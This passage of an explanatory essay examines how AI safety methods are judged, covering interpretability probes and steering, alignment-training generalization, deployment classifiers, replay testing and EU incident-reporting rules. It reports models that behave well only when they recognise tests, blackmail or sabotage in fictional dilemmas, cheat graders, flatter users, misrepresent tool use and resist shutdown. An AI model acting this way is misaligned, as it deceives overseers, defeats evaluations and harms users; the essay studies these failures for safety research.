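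score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

To train a probe, researchers collect examples with and without a property, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fit the weights w and the constant b to tell them apart. The team had predicted that a probe built from a few interpretable sparse autoencoder features would hold up better on unfamiliar kinds of text than one built directly from activations, but it generally did not. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, or removing particular knowledge from a model.

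These results led the team to reduce its work on the technique. They are good evidence against using sparse autoencoders to detect something that researchers can already describe and find examples of. Nanda and colleagues mention an exception, a study in which the autoencoders seemed better at detecting personal information, though they did worse when the data was only in English.

A probe needs labelled examples, so the comparison is less informative about finding things that nobody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders had helped researchers expose a model's hidden goal and discover that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place. Nanda and colleagues still consider them powerful for this kind of discovery. Others have continued to develop tools for it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni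 and colleagues, 2026), for example, presents a method that describes activations in ordinary sentences.

The team could have reached the same verdict by running its ablations and baselines earlier, without adopting a whole research philosophy. But it would still have needed a task on which to compare the methods, and reconstruction scores did not provide one.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

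Nanda and colleagues' main example comes from Anthropic. Before releasing its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic tested it for misalignment, or behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested, a problem known as evaluation awareness.

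If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, the rate that testers measure is

measured rate = (1 − a) × m

where a is the share of tests it recognises and m is how often it misbehaves when it suspects nothing. With m at 8% and a at 95%, testers would see misbehaviour in 0.4% of tests, or one in 250. A small set of tests would probably show none.

A team led by Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, tried to lower a. They used steering, which changes a model's activations while it runs. In a common version, researchers average the activations on texts that involve a concept, subtract the average on texts that don't, and get a direction, v, that roughly represents the concept. They can then weaken it at each step:

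new activations = x − αv

When Lindsey's team subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Directions from sparse autoencoders did not work better than this simple one, although Nanda and colleagues say they would have predicted in 2024 that autoencoders would make such steering easier.

The model's rate of misbehaviour in ordinary use may differ from 8%, because the tests were contrived and the steering only partly suppressed the awareness. Nanda and colleagues also say the direction might have contained other concepts related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused some of the misbehaviour, though they doubt this happened. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size is one way to check whether any disturbance would have had a similar effect.

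Anthropic's later paper *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) discloses that the company had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial dilemmas similar to those in one of its main misalignment tests. It attributes the model's near-zero rate of blackmail to this training, whereas Nanda and colleagues wrote that the tests were measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment. Both explanations may be true, since training on artificial dilemmas could itself teach a model to recognise them.

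Either way, a practical problem exposed the weakness of the 0% score, and a simple method helped correct it. This is a success for interpretability as an auditing tool, but it is much weaker evidence that steering will work on a model that represents its suspicions in a more complicated way.

### Hidden goals and harmful requests

A proxy task can also test understanding directly. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used to train it, then asked four teams who hadn't been told about this goal to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams succeeded. The team that failed could only talk to the model and had no access to its activations or training data.

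This is a much better test of an autoencoder than a reconstruction score, because the right answer is known and the auditors can fail to find it. But three successes in four attempts on one model are weak evidence of how often such audits work. Nanda and colleagues also point out that the training data auditors could search included the suspicious documents that had taught the model its goal, so some solutions amounted to a clever text search. There might be no such documents for a goal that emerged by accident.

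After a related exercise, Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its pre-release audits could catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. A model that hid its sabotage would be a harder and more relevant case.

Sometimes the practical task is the problem itself, not a proxy for it. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes take little extra compute because they use activations the model has already computed. But existing designs that worked on short texts did badly on long ones, where a harmful passage may be a tiny part of the input.

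The researchers changed how the probes combined evidence across a long text and trained them on more varied examples. They also found that a probe could settle most cases with little computation and pass uncertain ones to a language model. Google used the findings in probes it deployed in Gemini. Tests on short texts alone would not have revealed the problem with long inputs, much as R1's acceptance test did not cover what the factories needed.

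### Newton, Darwin and the two-week limit

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who formerly worked at OpenAI, objected that this way of choosing projects steers people away from important science. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how a theory of mechanics or evolution would change the world when they hadn't yet invented it, and considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. If the largest discoveries come from open-ended curiosity, then requiring researchers to explain how each project will improve safety will rule out the work that leads to those discoveries before it starts.

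Ngo's concern went beyond interpretability. He thought safety researchers had settled for small improvements and were forgetting that they could aim for a scientific understanding of intelligence, though he considered the DeepMind team more principled than much of the field. He suggested that AI researchers had made a similar choice before, when they turned to deep learning and put the study of cognition on hold to pursue results that were easier to measure. The result was extremely capable systems that nobody understands, which is the problem interpretability researchers are now trying to solve.

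Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it the field needs. But because many people in interpretability already prefer curiosity-driven work, they think the next researcher to choose a project will usually do more good on a practical problem. They admit they find it hard to tell how crowded the more ambitious research is.

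Other participants in the discussion rejected the assumption that safety requires a breakthrough. They argued that most progress comes from small improvements, and that enough of these could greatly reduce the risk. Whether that is true depends on how difficult the problem is, which researchers cannot learn from a proxy task.

Newton and Darwin are also better counterexamples to some parts of the proposal than to others. Newton's mechanics made precise predictions about the planets, so it would easily have passed a test that accepts any falsifiable prediction, but he might have struggled to name a final goal that his mechanics served. Darwin would have had trouble with the time limit, since he published about 20 years after he first worked out natural selection. Nanda and colleagues do allow longer limits where results take longer, and they describe two weeks as a time to check progress,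 not necessarily to stop. Like other histories of neglected ideas, these examples also have survivorship bias.

Supporters of the ambitious approach got some encouragement in 2026, when Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued that individual neurons are much easier to understand than most researchers had believed. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of the units he examined had one main function, counting the positive and negative sides of a neuron as separate units. By his account, a neuron in an older image model that had seemed to respond to both cats and cars actually detects a V shape.

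*I Can See Everything* (2026), a commentary on the claim, collects reactions ranging from talk of a historic breakthrough to interpretability researchers' descriptions of the work as fine. It concludes that the work is important but does not show that interpretability will soon be solved. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), one of Goodfire's supporting results is that removing the weakest 92% of certain neuron activations raises a model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

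That figure resembles the reconstruction scores that the DeepMind team learned so little from. It shows that most of the weak activations hardly matter for predicting ordinary text, but a rare dangerous behaviour might depend on them. To persuade a sceptic, Goodfire could use its map of neurons to find a planted goal or predict a failure that simpler methods miss. That would also be some evidence that a two-week limit would have ended valuable research too early.

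Lindsey takes a position between the two sides. As Nanda and colleagues describe it, his team members pick an interesting question or a strange behaviour and try whatever tools they like until they understand it. They find objective tasks useful as a final check but not much help before then, and they are wary of focusing on them too early. A researcher who has to improve a score every day may never notice an odd result that would explain what they are studying. Nanda and colleagues call the team unusually successful at this kind of work but doubt that most researchers could safely copy its approach.

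Lindsey's own team at Anthropic has nevertheless shifted from a long-term effort to understand networks fully to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, as Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* in December 2026. Its new reasons for the shift included incidents in which Claude models had attacked real computer systems. Two leading teams have made a similar choice, but both work at companies with urgent problems of their own, so this does not show that the whole field should follow.

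### When success on a test does not carry over

People who work hard to raise a score can end up raising it without improving what it is meant to measure. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". Suppose 90 of the 100 lies in a benchmark come with an admission, so the detector catches 90. If a more careful model writes an admission with only 5 of its 100 lies, the same detector will catch 5.

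They recommend continuing to look for flaws in the proxy by testing on different data and asking how a method could succeed without helping with the final goal. This is sensible, but it depends on researchers thinking of the right alternative. Experiments by Kutasov and colleagues show how easily a team with only one test could be fooled.

The researchers began with Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model that misbehaved in 22% of trials on a set of fictional dilemmas in which it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They then trained copies of the model on different datasets. Dataset sizes are in tokens.

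| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour on the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

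The last two sets of training data do equally well on this test, though their costs differ. But on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour, training on dilemmas like those in the test brought no improvement, while the advice conversations produced the best overall result. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on test-like cases is risky because it stops the test from detecting misalignment without removing much of it elsewhere.

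The same thing seems to have happened in a released product. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic used broader methods.

An ablation helped to show why the advice worked. An AI model had rewritten each answer in the conversations to fit Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this step, misbehaviour on the dilemmas was 19% instead of about 1%, so the subject of the conversations was not enough and the quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Kutasov and colleagues think the answers taught ethical reasoning, but acknowledge that they do not fully understand why their methods work.

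Lindsey gave a less optimistic summary seven months later, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Models can also learn different lessons from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents about how they were supposed to behave, then gave them all the same examples of good behaviour. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values. These models could score the same on a test that resembles the examples, even though they would act differently in other situations.

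Bad behaviour can be just as narrow. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) describes a study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on tasks that rewarded cheating. The model cheated on other graded tasks but did no worse than the ordinary version on alignment tests that did not involve grading. When the researchers told it it would be graded and made the grader visible, it did things it had otherwise refused to do, such as helping with a terrorist plot. An auditor who used only tests without grading would have missed this.

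### When success does carry over

Work on proxies sometimes produces broader results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery. The agents tried to improve scores on several public safety benchmarks at once without making the model less capable. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, on simulated conversations designed to provoke misbehaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

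Anthropic reports that, for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while experienced human researchers with up to eight hours each closed 20%. If the original model had deceived people in 40 of 100 cases, the agents would have reduced that to 6 and the human researchers to 32.

One likely reason these gains carried over, when those from training on fictional dilemmas did not, is that a narrow trick is less likely to satisfy several benchmarks than just one. Chen and colleagues also set an easier test. They checked whether a fix for deception reduced deception elsewhere, whereas Kutasov and colleagues wanted practice on a few dilemmas to improve behaviour in general. However, Chen and colleagues' new tests were still simulations, so a model that recognised all of them as tests could have passed by behaving well only because it was being tested.

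Real use provides a further check. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a study of models that often reasoned about what a test was looking for. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were, the opposite of what happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that scored better in OpenAI's tests still tended to do better in real use.

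Like the automated judge of freelance projects, these tests were better for ranking models than for estimating rates. If one model ignores warnings in 10% of tests and 4% of real cases, and another ignores them in 20% of tests and 9% of real cases, the tests rank the models correctly but give rates more than twice the real ones. A researcher deciding which method to develop mainly needs the ranking, but a company deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know how often it ignores warnings in real use.

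### How closely do today's tasks resemble the eventual problem?

The disagreement about practical tasks is largely about whether safety research should be judged by them. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current language models fairly well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. If he is right, many safety methods should look good on current models whether or not they will work on dangerous ones, so their success now is little evidence that they will.

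Nanda and colleagues reply that anyone who expects AGI to be wildly different from today's models should doubt almost all experimental safety research, not only theirs. They expect the first truly dangerous systems to be fairly similar to current language models, especially if those systems arrive soon. This is a fair defence of their work when the alternative is other experiments, but a weaker one when the alternative is theoretical work. However, a theory may also depend on features of current models that later ones lack.

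Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Reading the chain of thought was enough to explain why Gemini resisted shutdown in 2025, but it may not be enough for a model that does most of its reasoning without writing it out.

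The resemblance is closer for some tasks than for others:

| Task today | Eventual problem | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting requests for help with cyberattacks | The same task with newer models | Attackers change their methods |
| Finding a goal that researchers planted | Finding a goal that arose by accident | The training data may contain no obvious clues |
| Suppressing a model's awareness of a test | Testing a model that conceals its suspicions | One direction may no longer represent the awareness |
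| Explaining an action from written reasoning | Explaining the action of a model that reasons silently | The written evidence may be missing |

Success on the task is close to what the developers want from the cyberattack probes, so a theory that never improved detection would be of little use to them. But when a method is meant for a model that conceals its goals, success today mostly shows that the method deserves further work.

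Researchers can make some tasks more like the conditions they expect in the future. Nanda and colleagues suggest imitating the difficulty of checking an AI that is cleverer than its overseers by barring researchers from reading a model's answers and letting them show the answers only to a weaker model. They are more cautious about imitating models that may one day reason in lists of numbers instead of words, because nobody knows what such models will look like, and a task based on a wrong guess could mislead researchers.

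Researchers can also measure how well success carries over from one generation of models to the next. A team could choose its methods using only models from 2024, write down which it expects to work best, and then try them all on models from 2026 without further tuning. If the ranking held across several generations, there would be more reason to trust that success on practical tasks will carry over to somewhat later models. This evidence would not cover a change that none of the tested generations had included, such as the first model able to recognise every test.

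## What can field deployment show about a safety method?

Field deployment can show what a safety method costs, how often it gets in the way of harmless use, and whether the misbehaviour developers can see becomes rarer. It is much worse at showing how much harm the method prevents. Anyone at Digital could check R1's diagrams, but it is hard to check whether something bad would have happened without the safety method.

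A safety method's effect is the difference between the harm that would occur without it and the harm that occurs with it. Suppose a company adds a filter that blocks requests for help with fraud, and over the next year it learns of five people who used its chatbot to commit fraud. The filter did very well if there would otherwise have been 50 such cases, and did nothing if there would have been five anyway. The company cannot observe how many cases there would have been without the filter, and the previous year's total is a poor substitute because the chatbot may since have gained users and abilities. There may also have been cases this year that the company never learned of.

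The feedback that does arrive is mostly about wrongful refusals. A chemistry student may complain the same day if the filter refuses a homework question, but a fraudster it fails to stop has good reason not to report it. A company that adjusted its filter to reduce complaints would gradually make it too lenient.

### Ninety catches and 10,000 false alarms

Suppose people have 10 million conversations with a chatbot, and 100 of them are harmful. The company's detector catches 90% of the harmful conversations (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate).

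| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 10,000 | 9,989,900 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 10,090 | 9,989,910 | 10,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,090 flags are correct, so if the company suspended every flagged user, more than 99% of them would be innocent. This happens because harmless conversations are so common that even a tiny error rate produces far more false alarms than there are harmful conversations.

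Staff can measure the share of correct flags by reading the flagged conversations. At a minute each, that would take one person about a month. Recall is much harder to measure, because the formula includes cases that nobody has seen:

recall = harmful cases caught ÷ (harmful cases caught + harmful cases missed)

Finding the missed cases through a human audit, in which people read a random sample of the unflagged conversations, would be very slow. The ten misses lie among almost 10 million conversations, or about one in a million. Reading a million conversations at a minute each would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

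A sample of 100,000 would have a 90% chance of containing none of the misses. If the detector had missed 100 harmful conversations instead of ten, its recall would be only 47%, but a sample of that size would still have more than a one-in-three chance of containing none of them. Reviewers who find no misses therefore can't tell whether the detector is good or poor. They also make mistakes. If they wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 10,000 as harmful, they would produce about 100 false alarms in every million conversations they read, alongside the one real miss.

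Researchers can instead plant harmful conversations in the traffic and count how many the detector catches. If it catches 900 out of 1,000, its recall on similar conversations is close to 90%. Its recall on real harmful conversations may be different, because people who want to do harm may write differently from the researchers who imitate them.

Auditors can also look where misses are most likely. Suppose a second model ranks the unflagged conversations by risk, and nine of the ten misses are among the 100,000 it ranks highest. Reading those would uncover nine misses, while a random sample of the same size would usually contain none. OpenAI has described a tool called LASER that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to choose which conversations to evaluate. But auditors will still miss harmful conversations that the detector doesn't flag and the second model ranks as low risk.

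Another approach comes from biology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. Two detectors allow a similar calculation:

estimated total = (caught by A × caught by B) ÷ caught by both

If detector A catches 90 harmful conversations, B catches 50, and 45 of these are the same, the estimated total is 100, so A's estimated recall is 90%. This estimate works only if the detectors make their mistakes independently. If another 100 harmful conversations used wording that neither detector recognises, the three counts would be the same, but A's true recall would be 45%.

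### What Anthropic's classifiers cost on live traffic

False alarms and running costs are easier to measure, and a company can measure them without blocking anyone. In a shadow deployment, a new component runs on live traffic but its output does not affect users. The company records what a filter would have blocked and how much computing it used.

A shadow deployment can't show how people react to being refused, so the company has to turn the filter on to find out. A student might reword the question, give up or switch to another chatbot, and someone looking for dangerous information might become more careful.

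Anthropic ran a test much like a shadow deployment on filters that protect its Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe two classifiers, one for the user's message and one for Claude's reply. They trained both on examples a language model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content.

The researchers ran 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations through a version of the classifiers that blocks information about chemical weapons. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers also increased the computing needed to run Claude by 23.7%.

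Anthropic's public summary, *Constitutional classifiers*, reports that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant. This is weak reassurance, because 5,000 conversations are too few to rule out an increase that would matter to a large service. A rise of 0.38 percentage points would mean 38,000 extra refusals in 10 million conversations.

The average also doesn't show who gets refused. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more for questions about chemistry. If, for example, all the extra refusals were in the 2% of conversations that concerned chemistry, Claude would refuse an additional 19% of those. The false-positive rate also depends on what the rules forbid. With a different set of rules, the same method had a rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic.

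Sharma and colleagues considered the chemical-weapons version practical to deploy. But a year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which introduced Anthropic's next version, said that the refusals and the computing required had limited the earlier system's viability.

The newer version works in two stages, much like the approach Google's researchers tested for Gemini. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a probe that takes little compute, screens all traffic, and passes suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The example of 10 million conversations shows why this helps. Suppose a second classifier checks the 10,090 flagged conversations, confirms 90% of the harmful ones, and wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless ones. That leaves 81 correct flags and 100 false alarms, so 45% of the flags are right instead of 1%.

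However, overall recall falls from 90% to 81%. The second classifier also cannot detect any of the ten harmful conversations that the first one missed, because it never receives them.

Anthropic puts the newer system's computing overhead at about 1%, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on live traffic, which would be 5,000 refusals in 10 million conversations. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, the refusal rate covers harmless queries over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, while the overhead is an estimate for Claude Opus 4.0.

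The newer system is clearly cheaper, but the drop from 23.7% to 1% may exaggerate the improvement because Anthropic measured the two costs on different models. A classifier that costs one cent per conversation adds 20% to the cost of a model that costs five cents to run, but only 4% if the model costs 25 cents. The paper's claim of a 40-fold reduction compares the two-stage system with a more expensive classifier that the researchers built for the same project, not with the 2025 system.

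A filter that millions of people will use needs low refusal rates and low costs, but neither measures how much harm it prevents, since a filter that never blocked anything would do even better on both.

### Why user comparisons did not stop a bad GPT-4o update

A staged release goes further than a shadow deployment, because some users receive the new version while a comparison group keeps the old one. Companies call this an A/B test when they assign users at random. The test can show how a change affects anything the company records, but it will miss harm that goes unrecorded, develops slowly, or occurs outside the product.

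OpenAI used such a test before updating GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had generally done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their main concern was its tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the update based on the favourable measurements despite the testers' unease.

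The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and reached all users the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test compared the right models, but it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which were the wrong measures because people often give good ratings to an assistant that agrees with them. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to OpenAI's training signals, so OpenAI was testing the model partly on the kind of approval it had trained the model to get.

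The test may also have been too short. A person may enjoy a week of praise but months later regret a decision it encouraged. In its first explanation, reproduced on the company's forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

A test with better measures could still have been too small. Suppose an update doubles the rate of seriously harmful advice from 10 to 20 cases per 100,000 conversations. With 100,000 conversations in each group, the company would expect 10 cases and 20 cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a million in each group, it would expect 100 and 200, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

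The update also combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases based on testers' judgement, even when the metrics look good, and planned to let volunteers try some updates first. Volunteers may notice more than ordinary users, but people who enjoy testing new software could be less likely to take a chatbot's personal advice seriously.

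A/B tests can also overstate how well a filter prevents deliberate misuse. If the filter blocks someone who is determined to do harm, that person can open a second account, which may be assigned to the group without the filter. The harm then moves from the filtered group to the unfiltered one, which widens the difference between them without reducing the total.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

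Developers can also find out how a new model responds to real users' messages before they release it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI replays past conversations. The researchers take a conversation with the current model, stop after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next reply. AI graders check the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate automated audit looks for new ones.

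Before release, researchers can use graders to measure the share of replies with a particular fault and forecast how common that fault will be after release. They can then run the same graders on live traffic to check the forecast.

The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations with models in the GPT-5 series. In 13 cases where the frequency of a fault changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, they could compare replay with OpenAI's usual method, a set of difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour in the past. Replay correctly predicted whether the fault would become more or less frequent in 12 of those cases, and the usual method did so in 7.

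For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their replay forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the live rates. Replay did not clearly beat assuming that the rates would not change. It was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds, but not on average. The rates of 11 kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and replay was closer for eight of those. Replay is therefore most useful for misbehaviour whose rate changes, but developers do not know in advance which kinds will change.

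The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error seems to have come from differences between the replay's software and the real product's. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error for any fault would have been about 2.5-fold.

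A forecast can also look accurate when it is wrong, because the same graders score both the replayed and the live conversations. If they miss a subtle kind of deception, they will miss it in both, and the two rates will agree. The graders are AI models that also raise false alarms, which distort the measured rate more when a fault is rarer. If 2 replies in 100,000 are faulty and a grader also wrongly flags 10 harmless ones, the measured rate will be about 12 in 100,000.

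The sample of conversations with OpenAI's models excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. People with something to hide may be especially likely to use a temporary chat, so the sample could understate deliberate misuse.

Each replay also ends after one reply. If the new model encourages a rash plan, the replay can't show whether the user would have gone through with it or asked for more encouragement. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments, but an AI playing the user may not react as a worried person would. Replaying a million conversations will also probably miss a failure that occurs in one conversation in 10 million.

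Replay would have produced plenty of examples of GPT-4o's sycophancy, because the fault was common enough for users to notice within days. But a person or an automated audit would still have had to recognise it as a fault. Williams and colleagues report that their audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the researchers already knew about the behaviour when they checked.

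Replay is useful for judging a safety method because it can supply the missing baseline, an estimate of the harm that would occur without the method. Developers can run the same 100,000 conversations through a model with and without a new kind of safety training. If graders find 40 harmful replies without the training and 10 with it, the difference cannot be due to one group having more dangerous users. The comparison covers only harm that a grader can recognise from the text.

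After incidents during internal use of a model designed for long tasks, OpenAI paused the model's deployment and turned the failures into difficult test cases. It found that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. But it also changed the model's training and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, so the safer behaviour may have had several causes. Such tests can also be built only from failures that somebody noticed.

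### Counting incidents without counting use

Incident reports are the main source of evidence about harm that developers did not look for. They describe what happened to real people, often including events outside the product that no grader could have seen. One good report can reveal a new kind of failure and show where a safety method broke down.

Incident counts are much less useful than incident rates for comparing methods, because incident databases usually don't record how much each system was used. Suppose a database lists 12 incidents involving one chatbot and three involving another. If people had 100 million conversations with the first and 1 million with the second, the rates are 0.12 and 3 incidents per million conversations. The second chatbot's rate is 25 times as high, even though the first would look more dangerous from the counts alone.

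Even the number of harmful incidents, the numerator of an incident rate, is uncertain. A famous product attracts more press coverage, several reports may describe the same event, and victims may not know that AI was involved. A rise in reports can mean that systems have become more harmful, that more people use them, or that a new form has made reporting easier. A company that improves its monitoring may appear less safe for a few months because it detects more incidents.

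Developers could supply the denominators needed to calculate rates. Williams and colleagues reported their results per 100,000 replies, which allows comparisons between models with different amounts of use. But the rate of graded misbehaviour doesn't measure harm, because most bad replies do no damage and a few may do a great deal. Linking misbehaviour to harm would require following up what users did next, which is difficult and often intrusive.

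### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this monitoring mandatory. Under Article 72, the provider of a "high-risk" AI system must follow a written plan for monitoring it after sale. According to *Post market monitoring*, a compliance guide from Standard Intelligence, the main task is to collect, document and analyse relevant data throughout the system's life.

According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, an online copy of the amended text, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused it. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement or, as The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.73* explains, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

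A provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause, because a quick repair might destroy evidence. The article does not require the provider to say how many times people had used the system, so the reports alone will not provide incident rates. The monitoring data under Article 72 could supply usage figures if providers' plans include them.

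These duties have yet to take effect in practice for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk. It did not change the general starting date for Articles 72 and 73, so Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists them as applicable since August 2026. But when the Commission presented the proposal in Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), it explained that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply, so the related duties apply to no one before then.

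| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, including incident reports | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Articles 72 and 73 on high-risk systems | Formally 2 August 2026, without practical effect yet |
| High-risk rules for sensitive uses, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

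Many systems will remain exempt even after those dates. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk rules will cover a system already on the market only if its provider substantially modifies it, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans.

The duties for general-purpose models matter more for current chatbots. Providers of models that the Act classes as posing "systemic risk" must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code or by other suitable means. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until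 August 2027 to comply.

The code also addresses harm that companies may never hear about. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), companies that sign it must look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases, and give users and outsiders a clear way to report them. They must send a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. Wider searches should make the incident count more complete, but companies will still have to supply the number of conversations needed to calculate a rate.

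### Is it fair to test on users?

Staged releases expose users to faults that the developer has not found yet. A person who asks a chatbot about leaving a marriage, for example, has not volunteered to test whether its latest version encourages rash decisions. Asking users for consent does not fully answer this objection, because some of the people at risk, such as the targets of fraud, are not users.

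Defenders of field tests can reply that releasing an update without one exposes everyone to its faults. Suppose an update would harm one user in 1,000 within a week. Giving it to 1% of 100 million users for that week would harm about 1,000 people, while giving it to all of them would harm about 100,000. This is a good argument for a small, closely watched test of an update that the company would otherwise release to everyone, but a poor excuse for using the public to find faults the company could have found itself. OpenAI could have tested its GPT-4o update for sycophancy before any user tried it.

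If developers already have strong evidence that a filter prevents serious harm, it is hard to justify withholding it from a comparison group just to measure the benefit more precisely. Random assignment is easier to defend when they are unsure whether the filter does more good than harm, for instance because it might also refuse urgent medical questions. They could also compare two versions of the filter, which would give everyone some protection.

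Under EU law, a provider may test some high-risk AI systems in real conditions before putting them on the market. The Digital Omnibus extended this permission to AI in regulated products, if there are sufficient safeguards. For some kinds of product, each member state decides whether to allow such tests and must ensure a high level of protection for people's health, safety and rights.

Testing is riskiest with agents that can act on real systems, because an agent could leak private data or delete files during the test. Williams and colleagues avoided this by having a second AI model imitate the agent's tools. They gave this model extra material, such as a copy of the relevant code and the results of earlier tool use. An AI judge then saw pairs of sessions, one real and one imitated, and had to pick the real one. It chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.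 Without the extra material, it chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time.

Replay protects users from an untested model, but it uses their private conversations. The main replay study used only chats from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, and OpenAI removed identifying details first. Excluding everyone else's chats respects their choice but makes the sample less representative.

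## How much trouble-free use is enough, and when does it stop being evidence?

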